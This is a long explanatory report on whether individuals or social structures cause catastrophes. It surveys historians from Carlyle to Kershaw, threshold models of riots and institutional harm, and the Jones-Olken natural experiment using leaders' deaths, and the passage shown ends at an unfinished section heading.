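# Individuals, Small Groups and Social Forces as Causes of Historical Catastrophe

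## What the disagreement is about

Historians and political scientists have long disagreed about how far catastrophes are caused by individuals and small groups, and how far by institutions, ideologies, economic conditions and rivalries that would have led to similar catastrophes through other people. Researchers who study catastrophic risk have taken up the dispute because they want to know where the next catastrophe might come from. In this report, a catastrophe is an event that kills, or could have killed, at least hundreds of thousands of people, such as a world war, a genocide or a nuclear exchange.

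Both sides can find support in Adolf Hitler's appointment as chancellor of Germany. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him on 30 January 1933 through the legal, constitutional process, as the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Adolf Hitler is Appointed Chancellor* records. Hitler's party had lost heavily in the parliamentary election of November 1932, and the few conservative politicians around Hindenburg had other options. But German politics had been paralyzed since 1929, and those politicians wanted to revise the constitution along conservative lines with popular backing, which a mass movement like Hitler's could supply.

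### The terms

Beck and Jones, in *The Nazi Seizure of Power in Historical and Historiographical Perspective*, describe opposite explanations that historians have given for Hitler's coming to power. Henry Turner places the ultimate responsibility on a small circle of men whose actions, or failure to act, put Hitler in office. This is an *agency explanation*, which attributes an event to the choices of particular people. George Mosse held that Hitler, or something like Hitlerism, would most likely have come to power even without the world economic crisis, because anti-liberal and nationalist ideas were so deeply rooted in German culture. This is a *structural explanation*, which attributes an event to institutions, ideologies, economic conditions or rivalries rather than to who held which post.

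An account can include both structural and individual causes. Karl Dietrich Bracher, whom Beck and Jones also discuss, began with the breakdown of the Weimar system and argued that the resulting paralysis gave individual politicians far more influence over events than they would have had in ordinary times. On that view, the structure explains why a few men could decide the matter, but explaining what they decided requires looking at the men themselves.

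Any such account rests on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001) opens with an example. In January 1762 Prussia was close to defeat after six years of war against France, Austria and Russia, and Russian troops had already sacked Berlin. Then the Russian empress Elizabeth died. Her successor, Peter, idolised the Prussian king, Frederick the Great, made peace at once and ordered the Russian armies home. Byman and Pollack argue that if Elizabeth had lived a little longer, the coalition would have reduced Prussia to a middling German state, and Germany would not later have been unified under Prussia. The claim that Russia would have fought on under Elizabeth is much firmer than any claim about how Europe would have developed without a strong Prussia, which we can only guess at.

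*Capability* means the skill, knowledge and intelligence that an actor brings. Frederick was a very capable general, and he was losing anyway. *Leverage* is the amount of harm that one person's choice can set in motion, whether through office, followers, weapons or machines. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026), a survey of writing on the people and institutions behind global dangers, gives a clear modern example. The president of the United States has sole authority to order a nuclear strike and does not need the consent of the four key advisers. A president has the same leverage whether their judgment is good or poor.

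*Constraints* are the courts, legislatures, parties, armies and rivals able to stop a leader. The historian and Hitler biographer Ian Kershaw described a mild constraint in a conversation at the Carnegie Council. In May 1940 Winston Churchill wanted Britain to stay in the war rather than seek peace terms. He led the decision, but he first spent three days discussing it with the four other members of his war cabinet.

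That leaves *replaceability*, the extent to which another person in the same position would have done the same. Kershaw (2004), in *Facts don't reflect myths of power*, argues that a different Conservative prime minister might have fought the British trade unions less brutally than Margaret Thatcher did, but that falling demand for coal and steel, along with globalisation, would have forced any government to reorganise the economy. On this view, Thatcher was replaceable as a cause of the economic change, but less so as a cause of how it was carried out. Kershaw also thinks it doubtful that national assertiveness under another German leader of the 1930s would have gone as far as a general European war, and almost certain that discrimination against Jews would not have led to the "Final Solution", the Nazi programme to murder the Jews of Europe. Replaceability therefore has to be judged separately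 for each outcome a person helped to cause.

How much a leader's personality matters also varies with the situation. Fred Greenstein, a founder of the modern study of political leaders, held that leaders are interchangeable when decisions are routine, according to a Good Authority article on his work. They are nearly as interchangeable in an emergency so plain that anyone would do the same thing, such as leaving a burning room. Personality can matter most between these extremes, when a leader has to act and has more than one option.

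### Three claims that often run together

People who say that individuals matter may mean that individuals sometimes make a very large difference to events, that a person's ability rather than their office makes the difference, or that the number of people able to make such a difference is growing. Each of these claims can be true while the others are false.

Byman and Pollack hold that individuals sometimes make a very large difference, especially when power is concentrated in one leader, when institutions are in conflict, or in times of great change. They are arguing against Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, who denied this about the events he thought most important, great-power wars and alliances. He attributed those to the relative position of states in a world with no authority above them.

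Part of the disagreement is about time spans. E. H. Carr's *What Is History?* (1961) made him look like a determinist, but according to Times Higher Education's *Masters or slaves of their time?*, twenty years later he was ready to accept that Lenin's early death and Stalin's succession had mattered to life in Russia, at least in the short term. Kershaw reaches a related position from the opposite starting point, arguing that outside extraordinary circumstances, individuals speed up or slow down processes that impersonal forces shape. That may be a good reason to play down individuals when explaining a tax reform or a change in trade policy, but it is a weaker reason when explaining a catastrophe. If one ruler's choice kills a million people who would otherwise have lived, that choice matters even if the country's institutions look much the same fifty years later as they would have under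 someone else.

The claim about ability is typical of those whom Edele (2022), in *Do leaders matter?*, calls romantics. They think that great people shape events by vision and willpower (the Victorian essayist Thomas Carlyle is the usual example of a romantic). Kershaw rejects the claim. In the Carnegie Council conversation, he follows the sociologist Max Weber in treating charisma as something that followers project onto a leader out of their own fears and hopes. He also points to the "power cartel" of generals, officials and businessmen who stand behind even a dictator and have power of their own.

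Two of the twelve leaders in Kershaw's book *Personality and Power*, which Edele reviews, show why the matter is hard to settle. Edele portrays Helmut Kohl as something of an unimaginative nonentity. If Kohl had resigned as West German chancellor in 1988, he would have been a minor historical figure. But he was in office when the Berlin Wall fell, took the initiative, and left behind a united Germany. Josip Broz Tito, who led the Yugoslav partisans against the German occupation and then ruled the country, had gifts that Kohl lacked, yet the state he held together no longer exists. Tito gained his office by winning a guerrilla war, which Edele doubts the partisans could have done without him, so the comparison doesn't show that office matters more than ability. Ability can help people gain leverage as well as use it. Kohl's career is evidence that a person can use leverage to great effect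 without being brilliant, but it is much weaker evidence about how people gain leverage when nobody gives it to them.

The philosopher Émile Torres studies existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe damage to humanity's prospects. Torres (2016) argues in *Agential Risks* that a growing number of individuals and groups can do enormous harm, because some advanced technologies are becoming both more powerful and easier to get. Luke Kemp, whose work FJehn summarises, replies that the dangers we actually face come mainly from very large institutions, such as military-industrial complexes, the fossil fuel industry and big technology companies, because nobody else has the resources.

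Torres infers the claim from a trend in tools, and the number of dangerous actors could still be low. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), also in FJehn's survey, searched the literature for groups with both the wish and the means to destroy the world and found none. Their criterion is very strict, since a group could fall far short of ending humanity and still kill hundreds of thousands of people. Their result also covers only actors who are both willing and able, and the number of able actors could rise for years before one of them was willing.

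These claims are easily confused. Hitler and Stalin are good evidence that one person can make a terrible difference, but because each had a state, a party and an army behind him, they are poor evidence for fearing a gifted loner. They also have little bearing on whether more people will be able to do such harm in the 2030s.

### Guarding against actors or changing conditions

The dispute is about how to explain past catastrophes, but it also affects where to direct efforts to prevent future ones. If a few people can be decisive, it makes sense to watch them, screen them and keep them out of certain posts. If social conditions are decisive, prevention requires changing them, because keeping one dangerous person out of office only leaves the post open to another.

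Torres, who argues for paying more attention to actors, uses the term *agential risks* for dangers that arise because some agent acts, by intent or by error. Torres's shorthand for the two kinds is "terror" and "error", which differ in what the agent meant to do, not in the harm done. Torres complained that scholars had studied the weapons at length but hardly looked at who might use them, and *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) illustrates the point with two imaginary worlds. World A has many weapons able to destroy the world, and virtually everyone can reach them. World B has one such weapon, and only a quarter of the population has access to it. World B looks safer if one considers only the weapons, but its inhabitants are psychopaths, while those of World A are pacifists.

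The thought experiment shows that one cannot judge a danger from the tools alone. It does not settle whether to work on people or on conditions, because it stipulates what the people are like without explaining how they came to be that way. Torres's own account attributes this to structural causes. *Agential Risks* predicts that climate change and the loss of species will produce more apocalyptic movements, since such movements tend to arise when societies are under extreme stress.

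Error calls for a different kind of prevention. Torres imagines a future Earth of 10 billion people, 500 of whom have a button that would destroy everything. If each of the 500 has a 1 percent chance per decade of pressing it by accident, and the accidents are independent, the chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent, so disaster is more than 99 percent likely. With ten button-holders, the chance of disaster is a little under 10 percent. The figures are invented, but they show that disaster can be likely even when nobody wants to harm anyone. The danger in the example depends entirely on how many people have a button and how often they slip. Testing people's character would reduce it only if good character also made people careful, and Torres sees no evidence that it does.

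Testing character makes more sense when the worry is that someone intends harm. *Risks from malevolent actors*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, presents a proposal by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who argue that people high in narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism raise the risk of catastrophe when they hold power. Better measures of these traits might let societies make "non-malevolence" a condition of political office or of control over powerful technologies. 80,000 Hours says that Hitler and Stalin plausibly had such traits, and that better precautions would perhaps have kept them out of power. However accurate the test, screening achieves little if the next person in line would have done much the same.

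Kallenborn and Ackerman lean the other way, as FJehn reports. They would monitor dangerous groups but give priority to making societies more resilient, so that an attack does less damage whoever carries it out. Some measures don't depend on settling the disagreement. Requiring a second person's consent for a nuclear launch would reduce the president's leverage whatever the president's character, and whether the pressure to launch came from one person's rage or a long rivalry between states. The rule could fail, however, if the second person owed their job to the president.

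Torres has since moved toward combining the study of agents who would destroy the world with Kemp's study of the institutions most responsible for the danger. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres 2023) proposes joining the two because humanity has to deal with both. The proposal seems right as a research programme, but it does not specify how to divide the effort, and the best division may well differ by kind of catastrophe.

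### Three questions for any case

Particular cases are easier to judge than individuals and social forces in general, and three questions sort most of them.

1. What supplied the leverage? It may have been an office, a following, a weapon, a machine, or the actor's own skill in getting hold of one of these.
2. Was the person replaceable? The useful form of the question names an outcome and a likely substitute: would this successor, or this rival, have brought about this war or this massacre?
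3. What had to be in place already? The list might include a crisis, an army, an ideology with believers, a technology, or the absence of anyone able to say no.

In Russia in 1762, Peter's leverage came from the throne, and he needed no talent to use it. Elizabeth was not replaceable where the war was concerned, since Peter reversed her policy as soon as he succeeded her. But much had to be in place already: an autocracy in which one person could call off a war, a coalition that could not easily win without Russia, and a Prussian army that had held out for six years and could still use the reprieve.

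## The arguments for and against decisive individuals

Most current arguments about whether a dictator could have been replaced come from a nineteenth-century debate about great men. The writers in that debate mainly wanted to explain progress, and they thought more often about poets, inventors and founders of nations than about mass killers. Some of their arguments therefore apply poorly to catastrophes.

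### Great men and the societies that make them

In *Heroes and Hero Worship*, a set of lectures he began in May 1840, Carlyle held that the history of human achievement is at bottom the history of great men. His examples include Muhammad, Dante, Shakespeare, Luther, Cromwell and Napoleon. According to *Carlyle’s Conception of the Hero in Sartor Resartus and On Heroes*, he was reacting against sceptical historians such as Gibbon and Hume, and against mere cataloguers of facts. He thought neither left room for men who shaped their world more than it shaped them.

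Carlyle's view can be stated as an argument: large changes start with somebody's vision or will, and most people can only follow, so the changes would not have happened without the few who led them. The conclusion does not follow, because several people might have been able to lead the same change. Carlyle anticipated this objection. Some critics said that an age produces the great man it needs, and he replied that ages had often needed one badly and found nobody. He compared ordinary ages to dry fuel waiting for lightning. His reply is a factual claim worth testing, but he never counted the ages that had needed a great man and found none.

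Herbert Spencer (1873) argued in *The Study of Sociology* that a great man is a product of the society that came before him, as its language and tools are. The only alternative he saw was a supernatural origin, which would make the great-man theory theology. "Before he can re-make his society, his society must make him," Spencer wrote, and he concluded that the changes a great man starts have their chief causes in earlier generations. He supported this partly with a racial theory, which deserves no weight, about which peoples could produce a Newton or a Beethoven.

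Spencer also argued, without relying on the racial theory, that even if a great man could appear anywhere, he would be powerless without what other people had built up. James Watt could not have made his steam engine in a tribe without iron. Caesar needed disciplined troops, and Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian general who defeated France in 1870, needed a nation of about forty million to supply his soldiers. Spencer compared the great man to a grain of detonating powder that fires a cannon and sinks a ship. An explanation of the sinking must also include the shell, the gun and the industry that made them.

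Spencer's comparison is fair, but a gun also needs a detonator to fire. Spencer showed that a great man alone is not enough to cause a change. To show that the great man hardly matters, Spencer would also have had to show that the change would have happened without him, and the fact that the man has causes is not evidence of that.

Spencer also conceded that the capable leader is all-important, or nearly so, in early societies, whose histories he saw as little more than attempts to destroy or subjugate one another. He thought this ceased to be true as war stopped involving the whole male population and societies developed institutions that no king had planned. His case is thus strongest for things like trade and industry and weakest for decisions about war. He was also writing before the two world wars, which again drew most of the population into war.

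### Individuals as variations

The American philosopher and psychologist William James answered Spencer in an 1880 lecture, *Great Men and their Environment*, which begins with a boy who kills a sparrow with a stone. The early history of Europe is in some sense a condition of the sparrow's death, because the boy might not have been standing there if that history had gone differently. But anyone who wants to punish the culprit should look for the boy. Similarly, if a man slips on an icy doorstep and dies, the practical response is to put ashes on the step, however many other conditions led to his being there. For James, which condition we call the cause depends on what we want the explanation for.

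James's own theory borrows from Darwin, who had separated the causes that produce a variation in an animal from the causes that preserve it. James applied this distinction to people, arguing that physiological accidents produce an unusual individual, whom society then adopts or rejects but cannot produce on demand. He asked whether, if Shakespeare had died of cholera as an infant, another mother in Stratford would have had to give birth to a duplicate.

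Once a society has adopted such a person, he changes it, much as the European rabbit changed New Zealand, and the change limits who can succeed later. James accepted that such limits are real. Cromwell and Napoleon needed their revolutions, and Peter the Hermit, who preached the First Crusade, would have gone to an asylum in James's day. James thought that change requires both the individual and the society, and that neither is sufficient. He told Spencer's disciple Grant Allen that breaking eggs is likewise necessary for an omelette but does not always produce one.

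James thought that some people redirect a society because of their position rather than their talent. He included those "whose accidental position of authority was so critical" that they set a movement going, a description that fits Peter of Russia in 1762.

James had his own version of Spencer's detonator. A small electrical stimulus to a frog's nerve makes the muscle do seventy thousand times as much work as went in. He added that other irritants would produce the same twitch. In the terms used here, the stimulus has enormous leverage and is completely replaceable. The two men used nearly the same image for opposite purposes, and it cannot show which of them was right. That depends on how many other triggers were close at hand.

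James was much too sure of his own counterfactuals. He claimed that if Bismarck had died in his cradle, the Germans would still have seen themselves as bespectacled scholars with no appetite for power. He attributed the long obscurity of Sardinia and Corsica to the lack of anyone born there with enough patriotism and ability, and his only evidence was that the islands had never won independence. He was more careful about the unification of Germany and Italy. He thought an observer could have predicted unification, provided someone could start it, but not that one dominant state would absorb the others instead of joining them in a federation. In these cases, the individual explains the form of the change more than whether it happened.

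### Tolstoy on commands

In *War and Peace* (1869), Tolstoy argues that people who already hold power do not cause events simply by ordering them, because others can carry out an order only when circumstances allow it. The invasion of Russia followed Napoleon's order, but that does not show that the order caused it. Rulers issue many orders, most of which come to nothing, and historians remember the ones that happened to be carried out. Napoleon gave orders about invading England throughout his reign and spent more effort on this than on any other project, but he never attempted it. He did invade Russia, even though he repeatedly said he wanted it as an ally.

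The apparent power of commands is partly a selection effect, which Tolstoy illustrates with men hauling a log. Each man says where it ought to go, they haul it somewhere, and afterwards it looks as if the man whose opinion matched the result had been in command. Tolstoy also compares rulers to the wave in front of a ship's bow, which seems from the deck to lead the ship but is pushed along by it. In his view, saying that Napoleon had power explains nothing, because it only restates the fact that people did what Napoleon said.

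The selection effect is real, and anyone who reads a dictator's speeches for the origins of a massacre should bear it in mind. But Tolstoy went too far when he concluded from it that a command can never cause an event. Circumstances rule out some orders but leave several others possible, and somebody still chooses among those. Napoleon, for example, could have kept his army out of Russia in 1812. A fairly simple test is whether events change when the person giving the orders changes. They did when Peter succeeded Elizabeth in Russia, so the ruler was not merely carried along by events.

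Tolstoy was more convincing about the people who carry out orders. He pictured an army as a cone, with a broad base of soldiers who stab and burn but never command, and a single commander at the tip who never touches a weapon. The commander needs the soldiers to carry out the physical acts, and they need him, or at least his justifications, to relieve them of moral responsibility for what they do. Tolstoy concluded that the cause lies in the union of the two, but he immediately doubted whether the idea of a cause applies to such events at all.

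### A substitute for Napoleon

Karl Marx wrote *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852) about Napoleon's nephew, who had overthrown the French Republic in December 1851. Marx held that people make their own history, but under circumstances handed down from the past. In a later preface, he criticised Victor Hugo for treating the coup as one man's act of violence. Hugo had meant to belittle Bonaparte, Marx said, but had made him look great by crediting him with so much personal initiative. Marx argued that the struggle between classes in France had let a mediocrity play the hero. He attributed this partly to the millions of peasants on small plots, who were too isolated to organise for themselves and looked to a strong ruler to protect them.

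This explains well how someone without much capability can gain a lot of leverage, but it doesn't imply that Louis Bonaparte was replaceable. Few other people had his uncle's name, which Marx himself thought was important to the peasants.

Friedrich Engels went further in a letter of 1894. He wrote that chance made Napoleon, rather than someone else, the military dictator whom an exhausted French Republic needed, but that another man would have filled the place without him. As proof, he claimed that such a man had always appeared when he became necessary, and cited Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell. His argument assumes that social conditions create a need for a certain kind of leader, that several people are always able to meet it, and that one of them will sooner or later step forward.

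Engels's proof is circular unless we can tell that a leader was necessary without waiting to see whether one appeared. His list contains only cases where one did. A fair test would start from societies in similar trouble and count how many got a dictator. James had complained in 1880 that American political reformers were longing for a leader and could do nothing to produce one, which is at least one reported case of an unmet need.

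James's joke about a second Shakespeare is a weaker objection to Engels than to Spencer. Several people may want to be dictator, and when one contender dies the others remain, whereas nobody else was competing to write *Hamlet*. The argument that a substitute would have appeared is therefore more plausible for offices than for works of genius, and it becomes more plausible as the job gets easier to describe.

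The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov gave the argument better evidence in his 1898 essay on the role of the individual in history. In 1799 the politician Emmanuel Sieyès was planning a coup and looking for a general to support it. He first thought of Joubert, who died in battle at Novi that August. Other generals' names came up, and the part eventually went to Bonaparte, so a candidate removed by chance was in fact replaced. Plekhanov explained that an optical illusion makes this easy to overlook, because once Napoleon had taken the position he kept every other general out of it, and we never saw what they would have done.

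The episode shows, though, that someone else could have carried out the coup. Plekhanov conceded that another general might have been more peaceable, might not have turned all Europe against him, and might have died in his palace in Paris instead of in exile. He thought the effect on French society would still have been small, because individuals can alter particular features of events but not their general direction. But one of those features was a series of wars that killed millions of people. The wars are most of what an explanation of the catastrophe has to cover, and Plekhanov conceded that they might have depended on which general took power.

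The claim that another person would have done the same is stronger if named rivals close to power had already committed themselves to the same policy, in private documents as well as in speeches, or if several people were independently attempting the same thing. The most direct evidence comes from cases in which a leader or contender died by chance and we can see what whoever took their place did. Economists have collected such deaths systematically.

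### When a person makes a difference

The American philosopher Sidney Hook tried to avoid a simple choice between great men and social forces in *The Hero in History* (1943). He called someone *eventful* if history would have taken a quite different course without that person's actions. The Dutch boy in the story who saves his town by putting a finger in the dike is eventful, though anyone could have done the same. An *event-making* person is eventful because of outstanding intelligence, will or character. Hook's main example was Lenin, without whom he thought the October Revolution would not have happened. The distinction prevents the common mistake of inferring from the size of the consequences that the person must have been remarkable.

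In the late 1960s, the political scientist Fred Greenstein distinguished between whether the outcome would have been different without a person's act and whether someone else in the same position would have acted differently. The answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. A firing squad's volley kills the prisoner, but another squad would have fired too. A minister may resign in protest against a war when none of his colleagues would have, and the war still begins.

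A person makes a difference only if the answer to both questions is yes. How much of a difference can be written as a formula, which is the common core of most of these arguments:

*difference made = harm with this person − expected harm with the likely replacement*

We say "expected" because we usually do not know who the replacement would have been or what they would have done, so we have to average over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability.

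Take an example with invented numbers. A ruler orders a mass deportation, and a million people die. Without the order, 100,000 would have died anyway in a famine. If there is a 60 percent chance that whoever ruled in his place would have given the same order, the expected death toll under a replacement is 0.6 × 1,000,000 + 0.4 × 100,000, or 640,000. The ruler therefore made a difference of 360,000 deaths compared with the expected toll under a replacement.

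With the ruler, the order and the death toll unchanged, the estimate of the ruler's effect still depends on the guess about the replacement. The ruler's difference falls to 45,000 deaths if a replacement had a 95 percent chance of giving the same order, but it is 810,000 if the chance was 10 percent. Most of the disagreement between agency and structural explanations is about this probability, which nobody observes.

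The formula measures causal difference, not guilt. A man who gives a murderous order is responsible for it even if his deputy would have given it the next morning. The result also depends on when we imagine the person gone. If Bismarck dies in his cradle, as in James's example, the careers of a whole generation of German politicians develop differently. If he dies in office, his replacement is probably someone he worked with.

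Several political scientists have tried to specify when an individual leader is likely to make a large difference. Byman and Pollack's conditions, which include concentrated power and times of great change, mostly concern how much effect one leader's choice can have. The two support their case by comparing pairs of leaders. Bismarck and Kaiser Wilhelm II, for instance, directed German foreign policy within a few years of each other, but Bismarck worked to keep Germany's rivals apart, while Wilhelm's policy helped bring them together.

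Gautam Mukunda argues in *Indispensable* (2012) that a leader's individual influence depends on how the leader was chosen. Parties, legislatures and long careers filter out candidates who would behave unusually. Those who remain resemble one another, so the winner acts much as the runner-up would have. A leader who bypasses this filter may be much better or much worse than the person who would otherwise have had the job. Mukunda's best-known case is Abraham Lincoln, who had served a single term in Congress when he beat the far more experienced William Seward to the Republican nomination in 1860. Mukunda found that unfiltered American presidents appear disproportionately at both ends of historians' rankings.

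This is the most useful of these theories for thinking about catastrophe, because it gives a reason to expect a particular kind of leader to be hard to replace. However, filters tend to fail in a crisis, which may have structural causes, so the rise of an unfiltered leader can itself have a structural explanation. Filters also make leaders alike, but not necessarily moderate. A violent party that promotes the ruthless will have several ruthless people near the top, so its leader may be both very dangerous and quite replaceable.

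Robert Jervis's 2013 article *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* explains why any of this is hard to establish. Saying that a leader mattered means that someone else would have acted differently in the same situation, but we only see one person in it. Comparing a leader with his predecessor does not solve the problem, because their situations may differ too. Wilhelm II inherited a richer, more industrial Germany whose neighbours had had time to become alarmed by it, so some of the apparent difference between him and Bismarck may be due to their circumstances.

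### A hundred people in a square

The arguments so far have concerned leaders. In a model of riots that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978, someone with no office, plan or following can decide the outcome.

A hundred people stand in a square. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another 1, another 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all hundred are rioting.

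If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first window still breaks, but nothing further happens because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters and there is only one. The average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51. A newspaper would report a violent mob in the first case and a lone vandal among peaceful citizens in the second, and a reader would naturally assume the two crowds were very different.

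A believer in decisive individuals can correctly say that, in this model, one person's slightly greater caution made the difference between a broken window and a riot. A structuralist can answer, also correctly, that the person had this influence only because of how everybody else's thresholds were arranged. If the original crowd had a second person with a threshold of 1, making either of them more cautious would not prevent the riot, because the other would keep the chain going.

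The model rules out some versions of each position. The decisive person is not a great man, or even the person who started the process, and studying his character would not reveal his importance. Nor can a structuralist predict the outcome from a population's average anger alone. *Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026) gives an example with ten people. If their thresholds run from 0 to 9, everyone joins. If five people have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, the average is still 4.5, but only five join, because nobody has a threshold in between.

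### When an institution can withstand a push

Every rioter in Granovetter's crowd has equal influence. Harris and Topaz extend his idea to institutions, where some people have much more influence than others. They ask when harmful conduct will stay contained after an outside shock pushes a few members into it.

In their model each member has a *net threshold*, the amount of pressure from colleagues it would take, on top of the standing pressure of rules and incentives, to push that person into doing harm. Each colleague who is already doing harm adds some pressure, and the amount depends on who is influencing whom. Nobody crosses the line without pressure from colleagues or a shock from outside, and nobody who has crossed it goes back. An institution can then withstand any shock that pushes in up to *k* people if, and only if, the following holds for every other member *i*:

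*the sum of the k strongest influences on member i < member i's net threshold*

The proof is short. If the condition holds, no group of *k* colleagues can bring in anyone else at the first step. The second step therefore starts from the same situation as the first, as does every later step, so no one else is ever brought in. If the condition fails for some member, a shock that strikes that member's most influential colleagues will bring the member in.

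Suppose four colleagues influence an official with strengths of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the official's net threshold is 1, a number chosen only for illustration. No single colleague can push the official over the threshold, but the two strongest can together, because their influences add up to 1.4.

The condition also works for Granovetter's square, if we treat the person with threshold 0 as the one the shock has already pushed into rioting. Every rioter adds a pressure of 1. In the original crowd the lowest remaining threshold is 1, so a single rioter is enough to bring in another person. In the altered crowd the lowest is 2, so a single rioter brings in nobody and the crowd looks peaceful. But if anyone else starts rioting, both people with a threshold of 2 will be rioting, and the rest of the crowd will follow.

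In a flat organisation, where everyone has about the same influence, the number of people it takes to start the spread is roughly the lowest net threshold divided by the influence of one colleague. In a hierarchy, the number depends on the person who faces the most concentrated pressure. Harris and Topaz allow some members to reduce the pressure on others, for example through oversight or disapproval. They find that this does not improve the worst case, because the worst possible shock strikes only people whose influence is harmful.

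Harris and Topaz present their work as an alternative to blaming institutional harm on bad actors, and they argue that replacing individuals rarely fixes an institution. Their model supports that claim less than it may seem to, because it explains whether others follow a first push but takes the push itself as given. Their examples of a push include a directive from above and a change of leadership, so a single person in high office could supply it.

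Failing the condition guarantees only that some shock would bring in at least one more person. For large institutions, they add an approximate test of whether a small shock grows, which multiplies the overall strength of influence among members by the density of members very close to their thresholds. If the product is above 1, a tiny shock can grow, as an epidemic does when each case causes more than one other. If it is below 1, small shocks stay small.

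The model rests on some strong assumptions. People in real institutions sometimes stop doing harm, or refuse after having taken part. Harris and Topaz cite obedience experiments and a study of a German police battalion as evidence that pressure can lead ordinary people to do harm, but they do not measure anyone's threshold. They say that estimating thresholds and influences from real institutions is the main obstacle to using the theory.

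Their most interesting result is that any institution able to direct its members is exposed to some extent to harmful pressure. To direct members, a few people must be able to influence each one strongly, and harmful pressure is assumed to travel through the same relationships. Suppose any member must respond to some pair of colleagues with a combined influence of 0.8. The safest arrangement divides this equally, at 0.4 each. If the most easily pushed member has a net threshold of 0.5, the institution can be built to withstand one corrupted person. It can't be built to withstand two unless it makes members less responsive or reduces the standing pressure on the most exposed of them. Armies probably have little room to make members less responsive, because much of their usefulness depends on responding quickly to a few commanders.

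## Natural experiments: what changes when a leader dies

Jervis's difficulty was that we see only one leader in a given situation. Comparing a country before and after a change of leader solves this problem only if the change was unrelated to how the country was doing, which is usually not the case. Voters turn governments out in recessions, and coups are rarer when the economy is growing fast. Suppose the economy of a country that normally grows by 2 percent a year shrinks by 3 percent one year, the president loses office, and growth returns to 2 percent. The successor seems to have added five percentage points to growth, though the economy might have recovered under anyone.

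*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found evidence of this distortion. When a country's growth was one percentage point lower, the chance of a change of leader that year was half a percentage point higher.

The remedy is to look only at leaders who left office for reasons unrelated to politics or the economy. A president can die of a heart attack in a good year as easily as in a bad one, and we can then see how the next leader governed much the same country.

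### Heart attacks and plane crashes

In *Do Leaders Matter? National Leadership and Growth since World War II* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined how economic growth changed after leaders died. They traced how 1,108 leaders of 130 countries left power between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because assassins may strike when a country is already in trouble. That left 77 deaths from illness or accident. Heart disease was the most common cause, but an Australian prime minister drowned while skin-diving and a Sri Lankan prime minister fell from his horse. For 57 of the 77, Jones and Olken had enough growth figures to compare the years before the death with the years after.

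These leaders were about eight years older than the typical leader in power, but otherwise broadly similar. Past growth did not predict when they died, as we would expect if the timing were random.

For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. Growth always changes somewhat from one five-year period to the next, so they used two tests to check whether the changes around deaths were larger than usual.

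The Wald test compares each change with the change that luck alone would tend to produce in that country. In its simplest form, it is

*J = the average, over all deaths, of (growth after − growth before)² ÷ (2σ² / T)*

where σ is the standard deviation of the country's growth from year to year (a measure of how much it typically varies) and *T* is the number of years in each period, here five. If leaders make no difference, *J* should be about 1. Squaring the changes prevents improvements in one country from cancelling out declines in another.

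Three invented deaths illustrate the calculation. In the first country σ is 4 points, so the denominator is 2 × 16 / 5, or 6.4. Growth rises by 2.5 points after the leader dies, so the ratio is 6.25 / 6.4, or about 1, which is unremarkable for such a volatile economy. In the second country σ is only 2 points, and the same change in growth gives a ratio of 3.9. The third country is as volatile as the first, but growth moves by just half a point, for a ratio of 0.04. The three ratios average 1.64, but with only three deaths, luck would produce an average at least that high about 18 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of an effect, and detecting a real one would take many more deaths.

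The rank test makes fewer assumptions about how growth behaves. It ranks the change in growth around a death against the changes around every other year in the same country's history. If leaders make no difference, the change around a death is equally likely to fall anywhere in that ranking. With ranks scaled from 0 to 1, its average distance from the middle will then be about 0.25. For example, three deaths at the 95th, 10th and 60th percentiles would lie 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10 from the middle, an average of about 0.32. An average well above 0.25 over many deaths suggests that growth changes unusually when leaders die.

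For the 57 real deaths, *J* was 1.31. Luck alone would produce a value that high about 6 percent of the time, so it just misses the conventional 5 percent standard. The rank test meets that standard, at 1.7 percent. Both tests give stronger results for the 47 leaders who had held office for at least two years. As a check, Jones and Olken moved their comparison back five or six years, to dates when these leaders were still alive, and found no unusual changes in growth. The evidence that the effect lasts is a little weaker. When they also left out the two years after each death, the rank test for all leaders no longer found a significant change, although its result was in the same direction.

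The amount by which *J* exceeds 1 indicates how large the leaders' effects are. Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from year to year, so the estimated standard deviation of leaders' effects is roughly √(36 × 0.31 / 5), or 1.5 points. A leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five leaders in six, adds about 1.5 points to annual growth. Over ten years that would make a country about 16 percent richer than under an average leader.

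This calculation assumes that a leader's effect is unrelated to the successor's. If successors tend to resemble the people they replace, leaders must have effects larger than 1.5 points to produce the observed changes. In the extreme case, if everyone who could hold the office would follow the same policy, a death would change nothing even if the office carried enormous power. Deaths therefore reveal leverage only where the leader was not fully replaceable. They also show the effect of replacing the leader with the person who actually took over, which people in the old arguments about Napoleon and his rivals had to guess.

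Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was almost exactly zero. One of the larger increases followed the death of Mozambique's president, Samora Machel, in a plane crash in 1986. He had nationalised all private land and fought an insurgency, and the economy had shrunk by an average of 7.7 percent a year under him. His successor, Joaquim Chissano, moved toward free markets, multi-party elections and peace with the insurgents, and growth averaged 2.4 percent a year. This case alone could be a coincidence, since the war might have exhausted both sides by then anyway, but coincidence is a less likely explanation for unusually large changes across 57 deaths.

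### Where leaders are constrained

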